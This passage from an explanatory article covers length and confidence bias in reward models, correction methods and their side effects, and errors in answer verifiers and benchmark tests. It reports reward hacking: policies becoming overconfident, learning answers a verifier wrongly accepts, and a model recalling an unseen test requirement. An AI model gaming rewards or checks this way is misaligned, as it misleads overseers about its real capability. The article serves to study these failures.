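The reference answers also helped more than extra preference data. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 75.7% when asked to judge without further training. It scored 73.0% after the researchers trained it as a reward model on 39,000 legal preference pairs, and 79.0% when they trained it to write out its verdicts. Without either kind of training, but with the reference answer in its prompt, it scored 82.3%.

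Huang and colleagues also tested whether judges that did better on LegalRewardBench picked better answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 100 questions from two other legal benchmarks, and ten judges each picked the best of the four. The judges ranked in almost the same order as on LegalRewardBench, but even the best judge raised the average score only from 51.0, without any selection, to 54.3. The 2024 Skywork model's choices scored 50.9, so using it was no better than taking the first answer.

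### Correct answers that lose points for length

Fein and colleagues also tested the five reward models from their RewardBench 2 experiment on judging solutions to school mathematics problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then took one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution with more explanation and context but the same final answer, which raised the average length to 477 words.

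Each reward model compared the wrong solution with the concise correct one, and then with the verbose correct one. If its scores depended only on correctness, its accuracy would be the same both times. The last two columns show its accuracy after a correction described below.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Concise, after correction | Verbose, after correction |
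|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell right from wrong when the solutions were about equally long, but it appeared to be the most accurate of the five when the correct one was long. Testing it only on long correct answers and short wrong ones would therefore have suggested that it could recognize correct solutions.

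All four newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was long. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points, finishing not far above chance. The data curation meant to remove a preference for long answers had left a penalty on length strong enough that many wrong answers scored higher than correct ones. Some of the drop may reflect real errors in the long solutions, since a small model that rewrites a solution at nearly three times the length can introduce mistakes.

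Researchers usually check for length bias by correlating reward with length across a whole dataset, but that would have missed this penalty. AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised length in the mathematics test, yet its scores on RewardBench 2 rose with length (correlation 0.37). Answers in a mixed dataset also differ in quality and subject, so a positive correlation can coexist with a penalty for padding.

### Removing the length direction

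Before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point h in a space with many dimensions. Fein and colleagues computed the average point for verbose correct answers and for concise ones. The line from the concise average to the verbose one, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed each answer's position along that direction:

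h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

The reward model computes its score from the corrected point and is otherwise unchanged. If the final step is a weighted sum with weights w, as it usually is, the correction subtracts (p · h)(w · p) from the score. The first factor measures how verbose the answer looks, and the second measures how strongly the reward model rewards verbosity. If the second factor is negative, the subtraction raises the scores of long answers, so the same procedure can correct either a preference for length or a penalty against it.

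Suppose a reward model scores each answer as its soundness minus half its verbosity. A concise correct answer with verbosity 1 and soundness 2 scores 1.5. A verbose correct answer with verbosity 4 and soundness 2 scores 0, while a concise wrong answer with verbosity 1 and soundness 1 scores 0.5, so the wrong answer beats the verbose correct one. If the model scored soundness alone, the three answers would score 2, 2 and 1, and both correct answers would beat the wrong one.

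Real reward models don't separate the two qualities so neatly, but the correction reduced the gap for all five. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss on concise ones. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only about two points. The DeBERTa model fell to just below chance in both cases, which confirms that its apparent skill had come from length.

Removing a direction could also remove useful information. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, but AllenAI-Llama-8B and the DeBERTa model each lost about two points. Fein and colleagues accept any loss clearly smaller than five points, which is generous because five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

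In a more practical test, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions that a small language model had written for each of 807 unseen mathematics problems. The correction raised the average share of correct picks across the five reward models from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, whose share rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four averaged 69.4% both before and after the correction.

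The newer models gained nothing here because their scores were almost unrelated to length among these 64 solutions. Their length penalty showed up when somebody deliberately made an answer nearly three times as long. That penalty could still matter in training, where a policy can move towards answers longer or shorter than those it started with, but the study didn't train any policies.

The best-of-64 test also included an earlier correction, which estimates how reward changes with length across all prompts together. It lowered the average share of correct picks to 61.2%, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's share fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Each pick compares only answers to the same question, where reward can change with length differently than it does across the whole dataset.

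For general requests without a single correct answer, Fein and colleagues built a new length direction from answers to similar requests. A judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected choices for four of the reward models, but it preferred the original choices for AllenAI-Llama-8B, where the corrected ones won 46.2% of the time.

### Confident and agreeable wrong answers

Hedging can also outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated plainly. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 23 percentage points. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time. A policy trained with such a reward would learn to sound sure whether or not it was right.

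Removing a direction for hesitancy worked well, raising that figure from 26.5% to 68.1%. The corrected reward models still preferred a plain answer to a hesitant one on questions they had judged correctly, but on questions they had judged wrongly, all five preferred the hesitant answer on at least three of the four question sets.

Agreement with the user was harder to correct. The researchers selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. For example, a user might ask when Apollo 11 landed and add "I think it was 21 July". The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement often made them less likely to support correct suggestions too. A reward model can't just ignore agreement, because agreeing with a user who is right is part of giving a correct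 answer.

### Why long reasoning is more often wrong

Reasoning models, which write out extensive working before they answer, show a different connection between length and correctness. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared the lengths of correct and incorrect outputs on six sets of mathematics problems and found that longer outputs were more likely to be wrong, especially those above 10,000 tokens. Outputs near the limit of 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong because the model ran out of room, but the pattern also held for outputs that ended normally. It was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained on worked examples.

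The comparison pools easy and hard problems, and hard problems tend to need more working and produce more errors, so it doesn't show that shorter working makes an answer correct. For example, a model might use 2,000 tokens on easy problems and get 90% right, and use 12,000 on hard ones and get 30% right. Its long outputs would be wrong seven times as often as its short ones, even if length made no difference on any individual problem. Stopping the model after 2,000 tokens would leave the hard problems unfinished.

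Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lowering the limit on output length reduced accuracy, particularly on problems that need long solutions. They also tested two models that other researchers had trained to write shorter outputs. Neither was more accurate than the model it started from, or clearly less accurate, so the original models were probably writing some steps they didn't need.

Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Preference Proxy Evaluations did this with older models that didn't reason at length. The longer of two mathematics answers was correct exactly half the time, and the longer of two programs was usually wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest using length as a warning sign when choosing among several outputs. An unusually long attempt may mean that the model got stuck, but a short one can contain a simple mistake that only checking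 the answer would reveal.

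## Methods for removing length bias and their side effects

Reward models can favour longer answers or shorter ones, so Fein and colleagues aim for a correction that stops length from affecting the scores of two equally correct answers. Developers have tried to do this by changing the preference data, the reward model, the scores it outputs, the reward during reinforcement learning, or how they evaluate the trained policy.

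### Win rates with length held constant

If a judge likes long answers, a policy can raise its win rate against a fixed opponent by padding. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate. It fits a formula to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

log-odds of winning = quality difference + k · length difference

and then works out the win rate with the length difference set to zero. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the length term accounts for 0.30 of it. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a length-controlled win rate of 53%.

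This assumes that length and quality contribute separately. If a policy wins because its longer answers contain details people need, the formula may discount that win too. The control also doesn't remove all of the effect of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yuan and others in which a model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length it was told to write changed.

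Another approach is to include test pairs in which style favours the worse answer. On RM-Bench, the top-ranked reward model averaged 70% accuracy, but it chose the better answer 89% of the time when length and formatting favoured that answer and only 47% of the time when they favoured the worse one.

### Rewriting the training pairs

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) corrects the data with counterfactual pairs, made by having a language model rewrite an answer to change one property and keep the others. For example, a reward model might score "Apollo 11, which was a truly historic mission, landed on the Moon in July 1969" higher than "20 July 1969, 20:17 UTC". The language model cuts the first answer to about the length of the second without changing its content, which gives something like "July 1969". If the reward model now scores the answer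 with the exact time higher, length had decided the original comparison.

The researchers started from 49,861 pairs whose labels favoured the longer answer. They flagged a pair as biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the reward model's preference, which happened with 47% of the pairs. Each reversal became a new training pair, with the answer that won at equal length labelled as preferred. They also added pairs of equally long answers in which the rewriting model had made one answer worse, for example by removing a detail. They then retrained the reward model on about 412,000 pairs in total.

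The method relies on the assumptions that a rewrite can change length without changing content, and that any preference between answers of equal length reflects quality. The second assumption is risky on tasks with correct answers, because a reward model labels the reversed pairs. If the reward model can't distinguish an answer of 20 July from an equally long answer of 21 July, the new label is as likely to be wrong as right.

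Kim and colleagues then trained policies from one starting model and compared their answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Trained with the original reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| Trained with the retrained reward model | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The corrected policy wrote answers little more than half as long, and its length-controlled win rate nearly doubled. The reward model improved less convincingly. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its agreement with them rose from 25% to 49%, so it no longer strongly favoured length but did no better than chance. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy rose from 36% to 46% on factual questions but fell from 35% to 24% on mathematics, which is about chance level and a loss that the win rates did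 not reveal.

### Splitting the score in two

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original preference data but gives the reward model two output layers, or heads. During training, the sum of their scores has to predict the human labels:

training score = quality score + length score

One method trains a reward model to give each answer two scores, one for length and one for quality. An extra training term makes the length score track the answer's length and keeps the quality score from doing so. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score. An earlier method, by Shen and others, trains a small separate model to capture the effect of length, then discards that model.

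Discarding the length score assumes that it captured only bias. According to Lamparth and colleagues' survey, *ODIN* brought the quality score's correlation with length close to zero, and its policies scored higher than standard ones at the same answer length. Later attempts by other groups were less successful. When Bu and others rebuilt the method, a judge preferred the *ODIN* policy in 28% of comparisons and the standard policy in 31%, though the *ODIN* policy's answers were shorter. In Kim and colleagues' version, the length-controlled win rate was 12%, below the starting model's 17%, so that training run may have failed.

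Bu and others' own method keeps the length score and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. An answer to a request for a full proof can then keep more of its length reward than an answer to a request for a date. The policy trained this way beat the standard one by 37% to 28% in the judge's comparisons, and its answers were still shorter (228 tokens against 261).

Averaging several reward models helps less against length bias. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of faulty rewards but don't end it, because the models often make the same errors.

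### Subtracting length from finished scores

Post-hoc calibration corrects an existing reward model without retraining it. In a version that Huang, Qiu and others published in 2025, the developer scores many answers, fits a smooth curve of score against length, and subtracts the curve:

corrected score = score − typical score for an answer of that length

This method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. In the original tests, it raised RewardBench scores by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models.

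This correction lowered the share of correct picks in Fein and colleagues' best-of-64 mathematics test. Lamparth and colleagues measured its effect on the same five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval prompts together, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but the correlations among answers to the same prompt changed quite differently.

| Reward model | General prompts, before | After | School mathematics, before | After |
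|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

For the four newer models, calibration created or deepened a penalty on length for general prompts and created a reward for length in mathematics.

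Subtracting a line fitted to score against length can introduce a length bias where there was none. Suppose answers to simple requests average 50 words and score 1, answers to complex requests average 300 words and score 3, and length makes no difference among answers to the same request. The fitted line rises by 0.8 per 100 words, so subtracting it penalizes longer answers to the same request by 0.8 for every extra 100 words. In mathematics the line probably slopes downward, because harder problems need longer solutions and get lower scores, so subtracting it would reward longer answers.

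### Length in the steps of a solution

Process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, need a correction of their own. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, confirmed that padding a step raises its score, and proposed this formula:

corrected step score = (r − c) · b − α · length

where r is the original score, between 0 and 1, and c and α are constants. The term b comes from a second model, the bias estimator, which sees the step through added random noise. The noise is meant to hide the reasoning while leaving length and wordiness visible. In joint training, b learns to track length, r learns not to, and the product of the two has to predict whether the step is correct.

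To test the method, Zheng and colleagues had Llama-3-70B write 16 solutions to each problem. They gave each solution the score of its worst step and took the highest-scoring solution as the answer.

| Correction | MATH500, correct | Average length | GSM-Plus, correct | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Locally weighted regression | 39.0% | 591 | 69.6% | 300 |
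| *CoLD* | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

Accuracy here is based on correct final answers, so a judge's preference for shorter solutions can't explain the gain. With solutions from two smaller models, the gains were 0.2 to 1.9 points. The plain penalty shortened the chosen solutions but hardly affected accuracy. Locally weighted regression, the curve-fitting technique behind post-hoc calibration, lowered accuracy on both problem sets for all three models that wrote the solutions.

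*CoLD* has an advantage over general preference training because its training data labels whether each step is correct. These labels help train the model to keep any information that length carries about correctness. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that length carries some information, because very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning.

### When longer answers deserve higher scores

A complete proof usually takes more words than a wrong guess. If better answers tend to be longer, a line fitted to scores and lengths combines the bias with real differences in quality:

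fitted slope = length bonus + cov(quality, length) / var(length)

The second term is the covariance of quality and length divided by the variance of length, which is the rate at which quality rises with length in the data. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus of 0.4 per 100 words, and quality rises by 0.6 per 100 words on average. The fitted slope is 1.0, and subtracting all of it also removes the 0.6 due to quality, which penalises the proof for being complete.

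| Answer | Quality | Raw score | After subtracting 0.4 per 100 words | After subtracting 1.0 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof, 300 words | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong guess, 100 words | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The right correction would be 0.4, but scores and lengths alone aren't enough to determine it. That requires either varying length while holding quality fixed, as the counterfactual rewrites are meant to do, or measuring quality independently.

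Bu and others found this kind of loss in practice. Balancing the data by length and splitting the score in two each more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. Training a policy with the length-balanced reward model shortened its answers from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125 after. A judge preferred the standard policy by 45% to 25%.

Zhao and others report that reward rises with length only up to roughly 100 tokens and then levels off. A correction that subtracts a fixed amount per token keeps growing past that point, so it overcorrects the longest answers most.

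### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The simplest correction during reinforcement learning charges for every token:

reward = reward model's score − λ · tokens / 100

With a length penalty of λ = 8, an answer that is 50 tokens longer needs a score 4 points higher to get the same reward, whether the extra tokens are padding or a step of the argument that the shorter answer lacks. Park and colleagues added a similar penalty to DPO. It shortened the answers, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in DPO scores on answers the policy generated.

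Lamparth and colleagues looked for side effects of the penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a Skywork reward model with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, using four random seeds for each setting. The model wrote four answers to each training prompt, which was a general request, and training made the answers with above-average reward more likely. After 600 steps, the researchers tested every trained model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. On the open questions, the models also had to state how likely their answers were to be right.

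| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But at λ = 8, accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose by 4. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right answer was compared with one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% at λ = 8. Training without a penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the change.

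Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a correction removes one bias from the reward and training exploits another that is correlated with it. Hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" add tokens, and reward models already tend to score responses lower for them, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping them. The reward model also had other faults that training could exploit. In an audit by Wang and others, it favoured 10 of 17 suspect features that a language model judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official.

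The experiment shows the harm more clearly than the mechanism. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. "Overconfidence" here mostly means that the policy was wrong more often without becoming less confident. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model was rewarding confidence in these runs. They also didn't count refusals to answer, which would lower accuracy too, though they think refusals are an unlikely cause.

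The study covers one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a language model judged whether the open answers were correct. The changes in accuracy and confidence at λ = 4 were within the margin of error. Training also capped answers at 256 tokens, so the policies without a penalty had little room to become verbose. A penalty might help more where answers have grown much longer. The study found no clear sign of another feared side effect, a change in how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

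### Why scores on a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers before and after applying it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can always show whether the correction removed a bias or transferred it, even if developers know the true quality of every test answer.

Their proof imagines answers with three features: length, confidence and correctness. The reward model adds up all three, although only correctness matters, and the correction deletes length from the sum. In the test set the three features are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. Training, however, starts from a model whose own answers may combine the features differently. Rewarding length in such a model also brings in more of whatever accompanies length, and deleting the length reward reverses this. With a KL penalty of strength β, the changes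 are

change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β

change in correctness = −(correlation of length and correctness) / β

The table shows the results of these formulas for four starting models with β = 1. All four use the same reward model, correction and test set.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
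|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias transferred, worse answers |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every score on the test set is identical in all four cases, because nothing in the test set depends on the starting model. Adding more test answers of the same kind wouldn't help. (In the original proof, length and confidence have a positive correlation in the two middle cases, so confidence falls. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as a transfer, which is broader than the everyday meaning of the word.)

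The result shows that test scores can mislead, but not how often. It also depends on the test answers coming from somewhere other than the starting model. Another group trained ten reward models on increasingly noisy labels and found that RewardBench accuracy correlated at 0.61 with how well the resulting policies did after reinforcement learning. Such scores are useful for discarding bad reward models, but they can't show that a correction worked.

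Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a different check is sufficient. It compares the policies trained with and without the correction on both their true quality and the other features that training might exploit. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, but the check can only rule out a transfer to the features that are tracked.

None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed met this standard. In five works, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the survey's own re-tests. Twelve others reported better answers after training or selection but didn't measure enough other features, and the remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on quality. No work in the survey measured the trained policy's confidence. Several of the corrections may have worked well, but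 the published evidence doesn't rule out hidden side effects.

### Measuring the damage with ground truth

The effect of a length-bias correction on true quality is easier to measure on tasks with correct answers. For factual questions, a developer can train one policy with the correction and one without, give both the same questions, and count the correct answers. For poems, the developer has to rely on another judge, who may share the reward model's biases.

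The questions have to resemble the policy's intended use. Lamparth and colleagues would have found no harm if they had tested only multiple-choice questions, where the policy picks from a list and doesn't have to produce the fact. With 1,000 open questions, sampling error is about ±3 points, so even a single pair of training runs would probably reveal a 15-point fall. Smaller losses take more runs to detect. At λ = 8, the 95% interval for open-question accuracy ran from 29% to 52%, far wider than the choice of questions alone would explain, because the four runs differed so much.

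## Scoring answers by checking them: what it repairs and where it errs

Ground truth can replace the reward model altogether, as it does in RLVR, besides exposing a bad correction. DeepSeek-R1 popularised this approach together with the group relative policy optimization (GRPO) algorithm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

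### From a group of answers to an update

In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to the same question and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

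Suppose the policy writes eight answers and six are correct. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. Each wrong answer gets a stronger push than each correct one because there are fewer wrong answers.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
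|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and no answer is favored over another, even if one is three words long and another is three hundred. Eight wrong answers also all get zero advantage, even if some are nearly correct.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The division raises the sum of the absolute advantages in a group with seven correct answers from 44% to 66% of the sum in an evenly split group.

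The advantages of checking answers come from the reward, not from GRPO, which works with any numerical reward. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Liang, Li and colleagues, uses GRPO with a small model's ratings of open-ended answers as the reward.

### What checking repairs

Training on comparisons can turn annotators' 60/40 split over two correct Apollo answers into a 98% preference for one of them. A verifier that accepts both answers gives them the same score, so training has no difference to amplify.

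Length can't compensate for an error either, as it can when a reward model has learned length bias from human labels, because a wrong answer earns 0 however long it is. (Answers can still grow longer during training, for other reasons.)

The saving in labels is largest when the policy is already good. At 90% accuracy, only 18% of pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer, whereas a group of eight contains both kinds 57% of the time if the answers are independent. At 99% accuracy, only 8% of groups contain both, so most of the computation is wasted, but nobody has to read the answers. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out the groups in which every answer has the same reward.

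What remains is the one-off cost of writing the answer key or the tests.

A developer who replaces preference comparisons with verification also loses useful information. If nearly all programmers prefer one of two working programs because it is easier to read, a verifier that only runs the programs doesn't measure that readability.

### Deciding what counts as correct

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative rejects a correct answer, and a false positive accepts a wrong one.

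If the reference answer is "20 July 1969" and the verifier requires an exact match, it rejects "1969-07-20", which is the same date in another notation. A few lines of code that parse dates will fix this, although no code can determine whether "6/7/1969" means 7 June or 6 July unless the country's convention is specified.

Deciding whether "July 1969" is specific enough is harder. Suppose five of eight answers give the right day, two give only the month, and one gives 21 July.

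| Rule | "20 July 1969" (5 answers) | "July 1969" (2 answers) | "21 July 1969" (1 answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day must be right | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Any period containing the landing | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The strict rule penalises a true but imprecise answer as much as a false one. The lenient rule avoids this, but it also accepts "the 1960s" and "the twentieth century", so a policy that can't produce the correct date can still get the full reward by giving a vague answer. Partial credit, such as 0.5 for the right month, is a compromise, but someone has to decide how much credit to give.

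Checking answers therefore moves the dispute over specificity from the annotators to whoever writes the reference answer and the matching rule. That person may well know the purpose of the task better than a contractor does, and their decision at least applies consistently. But an answer key records only that one decision, without the disagreement that several annotators' labels would show.

The answer key can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems. An annotator who mistakes the date of the moonwalk for the date of the landing gets one label wrong, but the same mistake in an answer key rewards the wrong date every time the question comes up.

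### How often rules reject correct answers

Notation alone can cause a lot of trouble when checking mathematics answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o marked each answer against the known result, and on 1,000 of them its marks agreed almost perfectly with people's (kappa of 0.93). The researchers then tested three popular rule-based verifiers on the answers from one strong reasoning model.

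When these verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, 22% on the hardest dataset, and over 40% on a separate set of general science questions. Rules often miss equivalences that depend on context, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90°. The verifiers also rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

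Many other rejections have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Four verifier configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For the default configuration of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop at the end could be enough to cause one. Another configuration of the same library disagreed with the default on half of the rewrites.

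Ordinary model output won't contain stray punctuation nearly as often, so these percentages don't describe it. But they show why accuracy figures are hard to compare when papers don't state how they configured the verifier.

Xin also found false positives that follow an exact rule. One verifier accepted numerical answers within 0.01% of the reference, presumably to allow for rounding. An error of 1 is within that margin when the reference is 10,000 or more, so the verifier accepted every off-by-one answer in that range and rejected every one below it.

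False negatives bring back a preference between equally correct answers. If the policy writes eight correct answers and the verifier rejects one for its notation, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. With a 14% rejection rate and independent mistakes, the verifier would reject some but not all of the answers in 70% of all-correct groups. The real share is probably lower, because a verifier that can't parse one answer to a question often can't parse the others either, and if it rejects all eight, there is no update.

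A policy can learn to use the notation the checker accepts, which is harmless if the notation is sensible. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the researchers made the checker reject correct answers written in English, and the policy switched to Chinese.

### Language models as verifiers

A language model used as a verifier can recognise that 3 hours equals 180 minutes, but it also accepts wrong answers that a rule-based verifier would reject. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based verifier with a language model on 500 answers to competition problems. The rule-based verifier rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

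In one case, the rule wrongly rejected 0.028672 because the reference was 448/15625, the same number written as a fraction. The language model accepted a solution that miscopied the sum it was supposed to calculate and left its answer boxes empty.

Those figures come from one judge, and others err more by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model.

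Some judges accept answers with no content. In a study from the survey, researchers replaced answers with single symbols, such as a colon, or stock openings, such as "Thought process:". Llama-3-70B accepted these 81% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15%, and OpenAI's o1 6%. All three are old models, but even a 6% rate is a problem if the policy can learn to produce the answers that get accepted.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues combined the two kinds of verifier. A rule checked each answer first, and a small language model rechecked only the answers the rule rejected. A policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rule alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

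They then trained a language model specifically to verify answers. It recognised more of the correct answers than the untrained model had, but during reinforcement learning the policy discovered patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted. The reward kept rising while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct did not, and the policy's best average was only 55.6%. So a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't reliably predict how well it will work in training, and the same is true of reward models.

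### Tests for code

Unit tests avoid the problem of notation because they run the program, however it is written. But they must test the required behaviour and nothing more. Two audits by OpenAI show how often tests fail to do this, even in benchmarks that thousands of people rely on.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, which the model never sees. Three engineers reviewed each problem in 2024 to remove those with unfair tests.

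OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a re-review of 138 of the problems, chosen because the company's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. According to OpenAI's summary, the flawed problems have tests that reject working fixes.

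In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem involved making a tool take account of type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

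The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are bound to be common. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the rest.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with human supervision put the figure at 27.4%, and a separate review by five engineers per flagged task put it at 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

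This time the engineers found both overly strict tests and tests with low coverage, which let an incomplete fix pass. They chose low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the automated pipeline did so for 4.1%.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark must be broken tasks that a model passed anyway. The model may have submitted an incomplete fix that the tests didn't catch, or guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out. OpenAI caught one of its models remembering such a requirement on SWE-bench Verified. A test required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the name from the software's release notes.

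These are audits of benchmarks, and OpenAI didn't train a model on the faulty tests to measure the effect. But developers train coding models on the same kind of tests, and few training sets have had several engineers review every task. Training on the "get_annotation" test would discourage correct fixes that didn't happen to use that name.

False positives can also be common when someone searches for them. Gupta and Joshi report that on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

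### What the errors do to training

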